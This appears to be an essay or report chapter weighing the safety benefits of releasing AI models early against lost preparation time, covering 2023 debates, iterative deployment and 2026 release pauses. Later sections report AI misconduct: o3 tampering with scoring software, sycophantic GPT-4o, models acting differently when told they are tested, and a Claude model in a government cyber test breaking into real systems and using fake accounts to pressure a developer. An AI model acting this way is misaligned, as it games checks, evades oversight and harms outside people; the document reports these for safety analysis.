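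Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a planned experiment with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Each participant would watch two videos, one of expert predictions about AI's effect on the economy and one simulating a personal encounter with AI as a co-worker or a competitor. Both videos come in optimistic and pessimistic versions. Watching a simulated encounter isn't the same as using AI, but the pessimistic version would cover a bad experience, which the 2023 experiment left out.

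### Which risks do users notice?

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 to study what people know about specific AI failures. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios, many based on real incidents, about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, the user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests a dish with a cereal that contains nuts. In another, the user asks for fun places nearby, and Waso gives a real person's name, email address and phone number. Half the versions left out the failure, and participants had to say what they thought could go wrong.

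Participants were widely aware of failures that are visible in a model's answers, such as made-up facts. They often overlooked failures that start earlier, when a developer collects data or decides how to release a product. This is roughly what one would expect of people who learn from use, because they see only the answers. But 93% of participants had used generative AI, which leaves too few non-users for the survey to show that use taught them what they knew. They could have read about chatbots' false claims in the news.

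Li and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings. In one survey, people thought most risks of chatbots were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation, the two that ordinary users encounter most often. In another, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits.

Safeguards hide other risks from ordinary users. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for recipes and letters won't find out whether it could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and if she asks it to, it will probably refuse. Specialists can find out by testing versions with fewer restrictions, but most other people will learn about the danger only if the specialists publish their results.

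## Can the safety benefits outweigh the lost time?

ChatGPT's launch made the public more worried about AI and made rival companies hurry. Someone who wants AI to be safe may welcome the worry but regret the hurry. In the first half of 2023, a small group of researchers debated on internet forums which effect mattered more and tried to quantify them, measuring the harm in lost time. If powerful AI arrives sooner, people have fewer days to learn how to control it, although a day spent studying a capable model may be more useful than a day spent guessing what one will be like.

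### Products that are useful and often wrong

Andrew Critch has spent most of his career trying to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he wrote that OpenAI had done more good than harm on that risk, mainly because it had released products in a "helpful-yet-fallible form". People found ChatGPT useful enough to take seriously and saw it make many mistakes, so they could discuss AI in concrete terms. Critch also thought OpenAI's testimony to the US Congress had helped.

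He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and at under 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. This is presumably why he valued public debate so highly, since governments are unlikely to regulate something that voters see as science fiction. He also supported pausing the development of superintelligence, and wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from releasing AI models at scale because he considered its conduct reckless.

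One commenter found this combination odd, since Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had chosen to work with it. If OpenAI gets credit for the debate that followed ChatGPT, it should probably get some of the blame for Bing's chatbot too. Another asked why Bing didn't deserve even more praise than ChatGPT, since its failures were more alarming. A third answered that Bing looked like a rushed job, whereas ChatGPT looked like the work of a company trying to be careful and still failing, which ought to worry people more. He admitted that he hadn't checked this with anyone outside the field.

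### Would the alarm have come anyway?

The main objection came from a private chat that a reader quoted under Critch's post. If OpenAI had held back GPT-4, and AI had then developed more slowly because companies were not racing, some company would still eventually have released a model that frightened the public. This would have happened later, but perhaps at the same level of capability and with just as much time left before AI became dangerous. In that case, OpenAI's releases started a race without giving the world any extra warning.

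Some invented dates make the disagreement easier to see.

| | Public becomes alarmed | Dangerous AI arrives | Years of preparation after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early release | 2025 | 2035 | 10 |
| Early release, if the objection is right | 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| Early release, if the alarm moves more than the danger does | 2023 | 2034 | 11 |

In the second row, the early release only removes two years in which a few specialists could have worked quietly. In the third, it removes one year overall but adds a year in which governments and the public pay attention. Critch's argument holds only if the real situation is something like the third row.

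Critch's post compares what happened with a world in which OpenAI's products and testimony were less accessible, and with a world that had no OpenAI. But it doesn't estimate how much time was lost to the race. In the discussion, he argued that public concern should lead to a worldwide system of limits on the computing used for AI, with records and audits. This partly answers the objection, since the time lost to the race may eventually be less than it first appeared, but only if public concern produces rules that slow companies down.

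The reader who passed on the objection thought that Google was only about six months from its own releases, which would make the whole effect small. He also suggested that the speed of events had caused some of the alarm. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 all appeared within four months. If they had come out a year apart, people might have got used to each one without becoming worried.

Another commenter pointed out that safety researchers didn't need ChatGPT, because they were already doing good work with closely related models through OpenAI's API. He thought ChatGPT helped but didn't change their work much. The research on strange tokens described earlier fits this account, since its decisive experiments used the API and downloadable models. Any large safety benefit from the mass release must therefore have come mostly through the public and governments.

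### What governments did in 2023

The safety benefits in 2023 seem fairly impressive at first. On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a charity focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that the letter drew over 30,000 signatures. The *FLI open letter* page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Elon Musk among the signatories, and links the letter to coverage by most large American news organisations. The letter set its limit at a model the public could try, which must have made the demand easier to understand.

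In May, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing powerful models. Two weeks later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports that the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia, and cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. The weekly round-up *AI #14* lists regulatory proposals that Microsoft and DeepMind made at about the same time.

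On 30 October President Biden ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about twice as many as Epoch AI estimates were used for Gemini Ultra. Two days later Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up a government institute to test new models.

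All of this happened within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and it's hard to believe it would have happened in 2023 if the public had never seen such a model. But the timing doesn't refute the counterfactual objection, because a launch in 2025 might have led to the same hearings and summits in 2026. These measures also did little to make up for the lost time. No leading company announced the pause proposed in the letter, and Musk, who had signed it, introduced his own AI company that July. Biden's order required reports but set no limits, and the Bletchley declaration wasn't binding.

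Public debate also had drawbacks. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes a growing conflict, partly about identity, between people who worry most about AI's current effects on society and people who worry most about what powerful systems could do later. The pause letter brought this conflict into the open. Critch disliked the split and wanted both groups to treat unfairness, unemployment and extinction as connected problems.

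### How many weeks did ChatGPT cost?

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, both made estimates of this in early 2023, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind InstructGPT. Habryka replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible, and that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

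Christiano at first thought this was unreasonable. Investment in AI also depended on GPT-3, Google's decisions, good chips and many other things, and he felt that people who worry about acceleration tend to give each cause so large a share that the shares add up to far more than 100%. He was happy to accept the $10 billion figure once it was clear that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which Habryka guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that.

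He thought an increase of that size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. After accounting for other effects, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated a delay of 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly into general AI than most AI spending does, and he saw some chance that the rivalry between Google and Microsoft would have a much larger effect. When he learned how fast ChatGPT was gaining users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

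These are guesses by thoughtful people, made before most of the spending happened. Given the chip sales discussed earlier, the effect could be larger, up to several months. One commenter on Critch's post estimated the lost time at three to seven years, but he was asking how much later something like ChatGPT would have appeared if OpenAI had never bet on GPT-3. Many arguments about "OpenAI's impact" confuse that question with the much narrower one of what effect a single launch had.

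### The case against speeding AI up

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* starts from the view that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI should regard faster public progress as plainly bad. It addresses safety researchers who deliberately advance capabilities, but its reasoning also applies to a company that defends its releases as good for safety.

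The post first argues against the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work. It argues that research isn't an efficient market, and an idea that seems obvious to one group may not occur to others for years. Small gains can also compound, since new progress builds on earlier progress. And if every researcher made the same excuse, their contributions would add up.

Rohin Shah's reply was mostly mathematical. Conjecture had illustrated compounding with a graph in which a "small" early increase brought catastrophe much closer. Shah noticed that the increase was equal to everything the whole field would achieve in a third to a half of the remaining time, which isn't small. He also showed that steady exponential growth doesn't magnify an early gain. Suppose capabilities, C, grow at a rate proportional to their current level:

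dC/dt = kC

A one-off improvement that multiplies C by 1 + *b* then brings every later level forward by the same amount of time:

time gained = ln(1 + *b*) / *k*

If capabilities double every year, a 1% improvement brings the threshold that matters about five days closer, whether it is one year away or twenty.

Conjecture replied that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment today, that investment will have grown to far more after ten years at 20% a year. This is correct, and the result is about $12.4 billion. But if total investment was $100 billion and also grew at 20%, it would reach $619 billion, and the discovery would still add 2%. That is equal to about 40 days of growth, both at the start and after ten years.

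Compounding does matter if an event changes the growth rate, *k*, rather than giving progress a one-time boost. A chatbot that leads investors to increase their spending faster every year would change *k*, and the time lost would keep growing. Shah's equation therefore works well for a clever prompt or a one-off technique, but less well for ChatGPT's launch. Conjecture partly made this argument when it said that impressive AI models attract attention and investment, but it declined to build a numerical model because, it said, nobody understands progress well enough.

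Conjecture also argued that capabilities work brings so much money and prestige that people will always find plausible reasons to do it, so the case for it should have to be overwhelming. Shah disagreed that this describes alignment researchers. In his experience, they feel uneasy about contributing to a danger, and their friends would think less of them for it. He is probably right about researchers like himself, but Conjecture's warning applies much better to the executives of a company that sells access to its models.

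Christiano supposed that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, that their work accidentally advances capabilities about 10% as much as deliberate effort would, and that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Multiplying the three gives a harm of 1% to 10% of the benefit. He acknowledged that many people in the field would put the accidental advance at 100% or more of what deliberate effort would achieve. At 100%, the harm becomes 10% to 100% of the benefit.

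This calculation can't justify a commercial launch, because a company that sells a chatbot doesn't speed up capabilities by accident. Christiano seems to have agreed. In the same discussion, he wrote that people concerned about existential risk should generally want AI to arrive more slowly and smoothly, and that OpenAI was probably bad for safety on balance, though he didn't think the case was overwhelming. He and Critch both took the danger very seriously, but they reached opposite conclusions about the company within three months.

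### Why faster progress now can mean slower progress later

Christiano still thought that acceleration was less harmful than it seemed, because of capability overhang, the unused potential of existing models and hardware. When people finally use that potential, capabilities jump before anyone has had time to prepare. Using it early spreads the same improvement over a longer period.

Hardware is the simplest case. If laboratories buy every available chip this year, they can train much bigger models next year. To repeat the improvement, they have to wait for the manufacturer to make more chips, and then for someone to build new factories. Each step takes longer than the one before. A laboratory that had held back could still take the easy first step at any moment.

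By the same reasoning, Christiano thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. By 2023, developers would already have made the easy improvements, further growth would have been expensive, and safety researchers would have had a decade to work with a real language model. He guessed that faster progress changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture thought the change came with GPT-2.

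Kaj Sotala had made a related argument in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*. He gave up research on AI strategy because everything depended on what advanced AI would be like, which he couldn't know. Language models gave researchers something definite to study. InstructGPT, for instance, would confidently make up answers to questions it had no information about, which gave Sotala a small, real example of a system that misleads people.

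A commenter on Sotala's post asked whether it would be better to have ten years to prepare, with the relevant kind of AI available only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year of research with access to that AI is worth *w* years without it, the first option is worth 8 + 2*w* and the second is worth 6*w*. They are equal when *w* is 2, so losing four years is worthwhile if access more than doubles the value of research.

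That choice exists only if earlier progress stretches out the later stages. Another reply to Sotala doubted this, arguing that if the world already has enough chips for powerful AI and lacks only the ideas, faster research just makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and safety researchers lose those years. Some safety work also has to happen in sequence. The toy model in *A note about differential technological development* treats this "serial time" as the critical resource, which extra staff can't replace. Replying to the same idea elsewhere, Christiano said he had seen no real evidence that safety research depends on serial time more than capabilities research does.

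Whether the safety benefits outweigh the lost time depends largely on what limits progress. If the supply of chips determines when powerful AI arrives, an early product gives people a warning without bringing that date much closer. But if progress depends on new ideas, the product speeds it up by showing everyone which idea works. Both matter, and people who argue about OpenAI often disagree about how much each one limits progress.

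Even if early exposure helps, people need time to make use of it. Scott Alexander pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI was already preparing to announce GPT-4 when he wrote this.

### Christiano's sum

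In July 2023, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* estimated the effect of improving agents built from language models. Christiano thought these agents had received far too little investment compared with the models themselves. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day now, progress would be delayed by about half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to any estimate from 0 to 0.9 days.

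He also thought that a day when AI is very powerful would be worth about twice as much to technical safety research as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. Researchers would have dangerous behaviour to study in the laboratory, and governments would be taking notice. He thought the value of a day to policy work had already more than doubled in a few years and would double several more times.

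If *r* is the number of days that come back and *v* is the value of each compared with a day now, then:

net effect = *r* × *v* − 1

With his central figures, the world loses one day and gets back 0.5 × 2 = 1 day, so it breaks even. The result is very sensitive to both the 0.5 and the 2. The table gives the net effect in present-day days.

| Days that come back | A later day is worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
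|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The negative row comes from a footnote. Christiano notes that the time given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings the end forward by a day. Neglected areas such as agent design are above the average, so speeding them up gives some time back. He thinks better and more plentiful computing hardware is well below it, so speeding that up by a day brings the end forward by more than a day. He also believes later days are worth more than present ones, which makes the loss in that row even worse.

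He was much more confident that people should share information about what models can do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger than the harm from acceleration. Developers who underestimate their own models take too few precautions, and governments react mainly to capabilities they know about. The people pushing hardest for progress already have a good sense of what models can do, so they learn little from published evaluations. He thought that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the overall risk by tens of percent.

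### From shared evaluations to everyday use

Christiano wrote at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. He was writing about test results, methods for testing agents, descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and some details of how to build them, so his figures don't carry over to ordinary chatbot use.

The ratio of five or ten to one depends on somebody learning something and publishing it in a form that others can use. A person who publishes a careful test of a chatbot is doing a small version of what he recommended. Most ordinary use produces no public information, but it does produce revenue and demand for chips, so it has almost no safety benefit and still leads to some lost time. The lost time is tiny, at a fraction of a second per subscriber by the earlier estimate, so one useful report could easily make up for the time lost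 through years of subscription fees.

A mass release is harder to classify. ChatGPT showed millions of people what language models could do, and Christiano attributed its success to a large gap between what people believed about these models and the truth. He thought this gap would have closed by GPT-4's release at the latest. Closing it sooner is the kind of benefit he had in mind. But the launch also drew money into chips and data centres. Some of the lost time should come back to the extent that companies bought existing chips, but the launch belongs in the table's top row to the extent that their orders paid for new factories and better designs.

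### How the assumptions look in 2026

Christiano expected agents to approach human-level usefulness before any serious "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. An agent such as AutoGPT chose each step by predicting what a person would approve of, so it had no score to cheat on. Habryka replied that this wouldn't last, because developers would train agents on whole tasks and reward them for results. He also expected their written reasoning to become a less faithful record of how they reached an answer.

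On this point Habryka's forecast was better. Developers trained reasoning models and coding agents on tasks that a program can check, and the models began to cheat as they became more useful. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had sometimes tampered with the software that timed or scored its work instead of doing the task. The flattering version of GPT-4o, two months earlier, was a milder example of a model that learned to please its raters. Christiano had guessed that training on whole tasks would improve agents at most marginally, but the progress since o1 makes that look wrong.

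He did better with another prediction. He offered to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning would keep growing, and it has. His safety argument also depends on people being able to read that reasoning, so OpenAI's reported plan to let a model do more of its thinking without words would undermine his argument.

Governments have responded to visible capabilities less reliably than he hoped. The events of 2023 fit his view well, and so does the European Union's decision to add special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models to its AI Act after the 2021 draft. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, even though the best models had become far more capable since Biden signed it. In the United States, at least, the change of government affected policy more than the growth in capabilities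 did.

It's harder to say whether safety work has grown as he expected. Governments now run testing institutes, thousands of people have attacked AI agents in organised contests, and researchers can study cheating and flattery in real systems, which they could only imagine in 2015. This suggests that a day of safety research is worth more now than in early 2023. His factor of two seems modest for technical work, though nobody has measured it.

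The idea that lost time comes back has less support. Growth in chip sales slowed after the surge of 2023, as one would expect if companies had used up the easy purchases, but spending on AI has kept rising steeply. Christiano made his half-day estimate for cheap improvements to agents, at a time when hardly anyone was investing in them. Companies now spend billions on agents, so many of those improvements have presumably been made already. By his reasoning, speeding up agents by a day in 2026 should give back less than half a day.

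## Is it safer to release models early or to hold them back?

OpenAI began to defend gradual release when most of the abuse it saw was things like spam and offensive stories. By November 2026, Anthropic had stopped releasing its newest and most capable models to the public because it didn't think its filters were good enough at catching dangerous requests. OpenAI's reasons may not apply to the models of 2026, even if they were good in 2022.

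### Why OpenAI chose gradual release

The first reason for iterative deployment is that laboratory tests miss some problems. In its 2022 statement, OpenAI wrote that it had learned far more about misuse from running the API than it could have from research alone. But the releases it described were gradual. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both started with small groups of users, and the company tried riskier uses with a few customers before allowing them more widely. It added that some models benefit more than others from study before release, and that it wasn't recommending its approach to every developer.

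The second reason, which OpenAI emphasised in 2023, is that releasing a series of slightly stronger systems gives society time to adapt its laws and jobs. OpenAI wanted to avoid situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right". It also thought that planning was very difficult without real systems to learn from, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

In 2025 OpenAI put more weight on a third reason, that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, to arrive suddenly. Systems that could solve only toy problems would turn into systems that could change the world. In that case, experience with weak systems would be of little use, except as practice in being careful. OpenAI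 now sees AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The company also uses this to explain why people disagreed about ChatGPT. Those who expected smooth progress saw the launch as a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw it as a setback.

### What has to be continuous

The third reason holds only if capabilities rise smoothly and failures change gradually, so that a safeguard that works on this year's model still mostly works on next year's. But steady improvement in one skill can abruptly change what a model can do. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes 100 steps in a row, and a developer releases three models that get each step right 95%, 98% and 99.5% of the time. Their chances of completing the attack are 0.6%, 13% and 61%. Experience with the first model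 would suggest there was nothing to worry about, but two releases later the attack would usually succeed.

Real attacks can succeed despite some mistakes, so the jump would probably be less extreme. Developers can also measure a model's accuracy on single steps and use it to predict the jump. That is a good reason to test carefully, but such testing doesn't require millions of users.

OpenAI, the leading advocate of iterative deployment, is less confident in it than its slogan suggests. It calls the lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially if developers change their training methods. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. In that case, it might limit them to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI had described these options by 2025, and other companies did roughly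 the same in 2026.

### The argument over GPT-2

OpenAI gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, as an example of the old way of thinking. The company announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published a copy of about the same size.

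In 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as treating a system "with outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and was the first-named author of OpenAI's 2022 statement before leaving the company in 2024, objected publicly. He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He was more worried about the attitude he saw behind the new account, that OpenAI should keep releasing products unless people who raise concerns have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

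The dates support Brundage. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, which is gradual by any ordinary standard and slower than many of its releases since. OpenAI is right that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019. Delaying a harmless model also does much less harm than releasing a dangerous one. If one delay in a hundred prevents a harm more than a hundred times as bad as a delay, the delays are worthwhile, even though the other 99 turn out to be unnecessary.

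The copy from Brown is a better argument against the caution, because a staged release only delays access until somebody else publishes an equivalent model, which took about six months in this case.

### Testing a drug on its customers

Some critics compare iterative deployment to a drug company that discovers side effects by selling the drug. Defenders usually reply that drug companies do discover side effects this way. If a trial has 3,000 participants and a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, the chance that even one case appears is about 26%. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Rare chatbot failures are hard to find before release for the same reason.

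A drug goes on sale only after it has been tested on volunteers who knew what they were joining and approved by a regulator with no stake in the profits. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether their tests were good enough. OpenAI's early API was closer to a drug trial, since it began with customers who had applied and whom the company could monitor, but ChatGPT was open to the public from its first day.

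The comparison with drugs is also too favorable to AI companies in one respect. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, but a misused model can harm other people, such as the owner of a hacked computer, and a warning on the chat page doesn't get their consent.

Even a cautious trial can fail if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI first tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of users, and they liked it, but that didn't show whether the model was good for them.

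### When models change faster than people learn

Scott Alexander objected that OpenAI wasn't waiting for society to adapt between releases. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out three and a half months apart, which is enough time to patch a filter but not to pass a law or complete most academic studies.

The pace of releases has since become a problem even for people who work quickly. The pseudonymous outside tester peralice had reported that telling models they were being tested did little to stop them cheating. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, whose behaviour did change when it was told (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The earlier finding still held for older models, but anyone who read it a week late would have been misled about the newest one.

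OpenAI could reply that it learns much faster than society does. It can see a new kind of abuse in its records and block it within a week. This is a fair defence of its first reason for gradual release but not of the second, because courts and schools can't work that fast.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait as a trial. The wait is meant for safety checks inside the company, so it gives everyone else more time only if it also slows the arrival of new models, which two weeks will hardly do.

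### Do lessons from weak models apply to strong ones?

Many alignment researchers doubt that even a slow series of releases would be enough preparation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the starkest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can fix their mistakes only until an AI is strong enough to overpower humanity, after which a serious mistake is final. Methods developed before that point have to work after it, without ever having been tried on an AI that strong. A weak model may behave well only because it couldn't succeed at anything worse, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a model that could succeed would behave.

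Amodei, who is far more optimistic, agrees that researchers learned little about this danger from the early models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes and summarises a September 2026 essay in which he compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Those models couldn't pursue a goal coherently or carry out cyberattacks. He was explaining why he thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause had come too soon, but the comparison counts equally against the idea that releasing those models taught the world how to align later ones.

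Some early lessons have lasted, though. Programmers noticed prompt injection in GPT-3, and it still worked on much stronger agents three years later. Researchers knew about sycophancy before it caused a crisis at OpenAI. Such lessons last when newer models share the design or training that caused the failure. Lessons about what criminals want should last even longer, since they depend on people rather than on the model.

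Reassuring findings from early releases are the ones most likely to stop being true of later models. A model that fails at a task this year may manage it next year, and a model that behaves well when it can't tell a test from real work may behave differently once it can. Early release is therefore a good way to find problems but a poor way to show that a stronger model will be safe.

### What companies held back in 2026

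Anthropic had held back a model before, when it delayed Claude in 2022 for fear of starting a race. In 2026 it was more concerned about misuse. That April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted companies and groups that maintain important software to find and fix those flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool.

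In late October, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users only, and kept it limited for the first weeks. The model already ranked first on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A limited release like this isn't necessarily a safety measure, because companies also start with a few customers when they are short of chips or want to fix bugs, and outsiders can easily credit them with caution they never claimed.

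Anthropic then went further, and on 30 November Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of all new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He explained that the company's misuse classifiers, which are programs that try to recognise and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has no end date and lasts until the classifiers improve.

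Several news reports confused the release pause with a different decision in the same essay. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing Claude models remain available. Only the training delay directly slows capabilities, because it affects how soon a stronger model exists, while the release pause affects what the public can use.

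A company can hold a model back from the public while its own engineers use it to build the next one. The public then can't look for faults, but capabilities advance almost as fast as before. Amodei has partly addressed this problem by saying that Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Nolan reports that more than 100 employees are moving from teams that build models to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. That probably slows capabilities somewhat too, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

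Investors didn't seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost the company little money, or that a model worth delaying must be very good. But rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption had also been circulating all weekend, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

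Amodei (2026) wants competitors to follow his example, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible companies can influence others because talented people and customers prefer them. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. If OpenAI and Google keep releasing models while Anthropic waits, the public will soon have something equivalent anyway, as it did with GPT-2. He therefore also wants a law. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he proposes requiring outside testing and blocking companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match.

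### Would holding models back prevent misuse?

Misuse is the most obvious drawback of public access. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post of 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The attackers used programs that let a model search a network for weaknesses, try one, and learn from the result. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that these programs made attacks faster and cheaper but gave attackers no new kinds of ability. According to the agency, good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

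This supports caution, but it doesn't clearly support keeping models like Claude from the public. The agency blamed the spread of the programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Withholding Claude wouldn't affect attackers who run a different model from downloaded weights. It could do more against resellers, because they sell access to commercial models that the developers still control. A developer can check who is using its model much more easily with a few hundred known customers than with a hundred million accounts.

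The attack programs also complicate the case for public probing. The agency says this kind of software began as a red-teaming tool, meant to find weaknesses so that a system's owners could fix them. It works equally well for someone who wants to exploit those weaknesses, so the same public work can both improve understanding of safety and lead to more attacks.

Defenders also lose out if they can't use strong models. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief executive as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. But David Chismon, who co-wrote the blog post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences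 aren't yet reliable.

Releasing a model only to selected defenders is meant to help them fix flaws without helping attackers exploit them, and its value depends on how long the head start lasts. Suppose that defenders with access to a restricted model repair a fifth of the remaining flaws every month. If attackers get an equally good open model after six months, 26% of the flaws will be left. After three months, 51% would be left. If nobody had early access, all of them would remain. The figures are invented, but they show why holding a model back completely may be worse than giving it to defenders if others will publish something similar soon.

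The flaws left at the end would also be concentrated at organisations that no developer thought to select. Developers would probably include a large bank but not a small hospital's software supplier.

### What the public can't find if it can't look

Testing by the public has been useful partly because nobody needed permission to do it. peralice's study of Fable 5.2 took a couple of days and used a model that anyone could pay for. If Anthropic had held that model back, the public would have had to rely on what the company chose to report. People also form their views of AI from the models they can try. When the strongest models are private, voters and politicians may be six months or a year behind in their sense of what AI can do, and a later release will seem like the sudden jump that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

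Releasing a model only to selected users can reveal some of the failures that public use would. Suppose a developer gives a model to 50 organisations with 200 users each, and each user has 20 conversations a week. That makes 200,000 conversations a week, enough to expect two cases of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A restricted release can therefore reveal fairly rare failures if they occur in the kind of work those organisations do. It would probably never reveal a chatbot encouraging a lonely teenager's delusions, because the users wouldn't include lonely teenagers. Business customers may also have contracts that prevent them from publishing what they find.

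Outside researchers can look for particular dangers, but this has its own risks. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it real internet access, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

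AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It has since resumed most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Withholding a model from the public therefore doesn't keep people safe from it, since even a careful government laboratory let one out.

### Assessors inside the companies

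In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR would have access like that of employees. Amodei had admitted that in the company's own risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by Ball). In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope agreed with the company.

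These assessors can see much more than the public can, including unreleased models and records of how they behave inside the company. Anthropic has already benefited from preparing records for one of them, METR. It had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. While collecting records to share with METR, its staff found a fourth in a set that the search had missed (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

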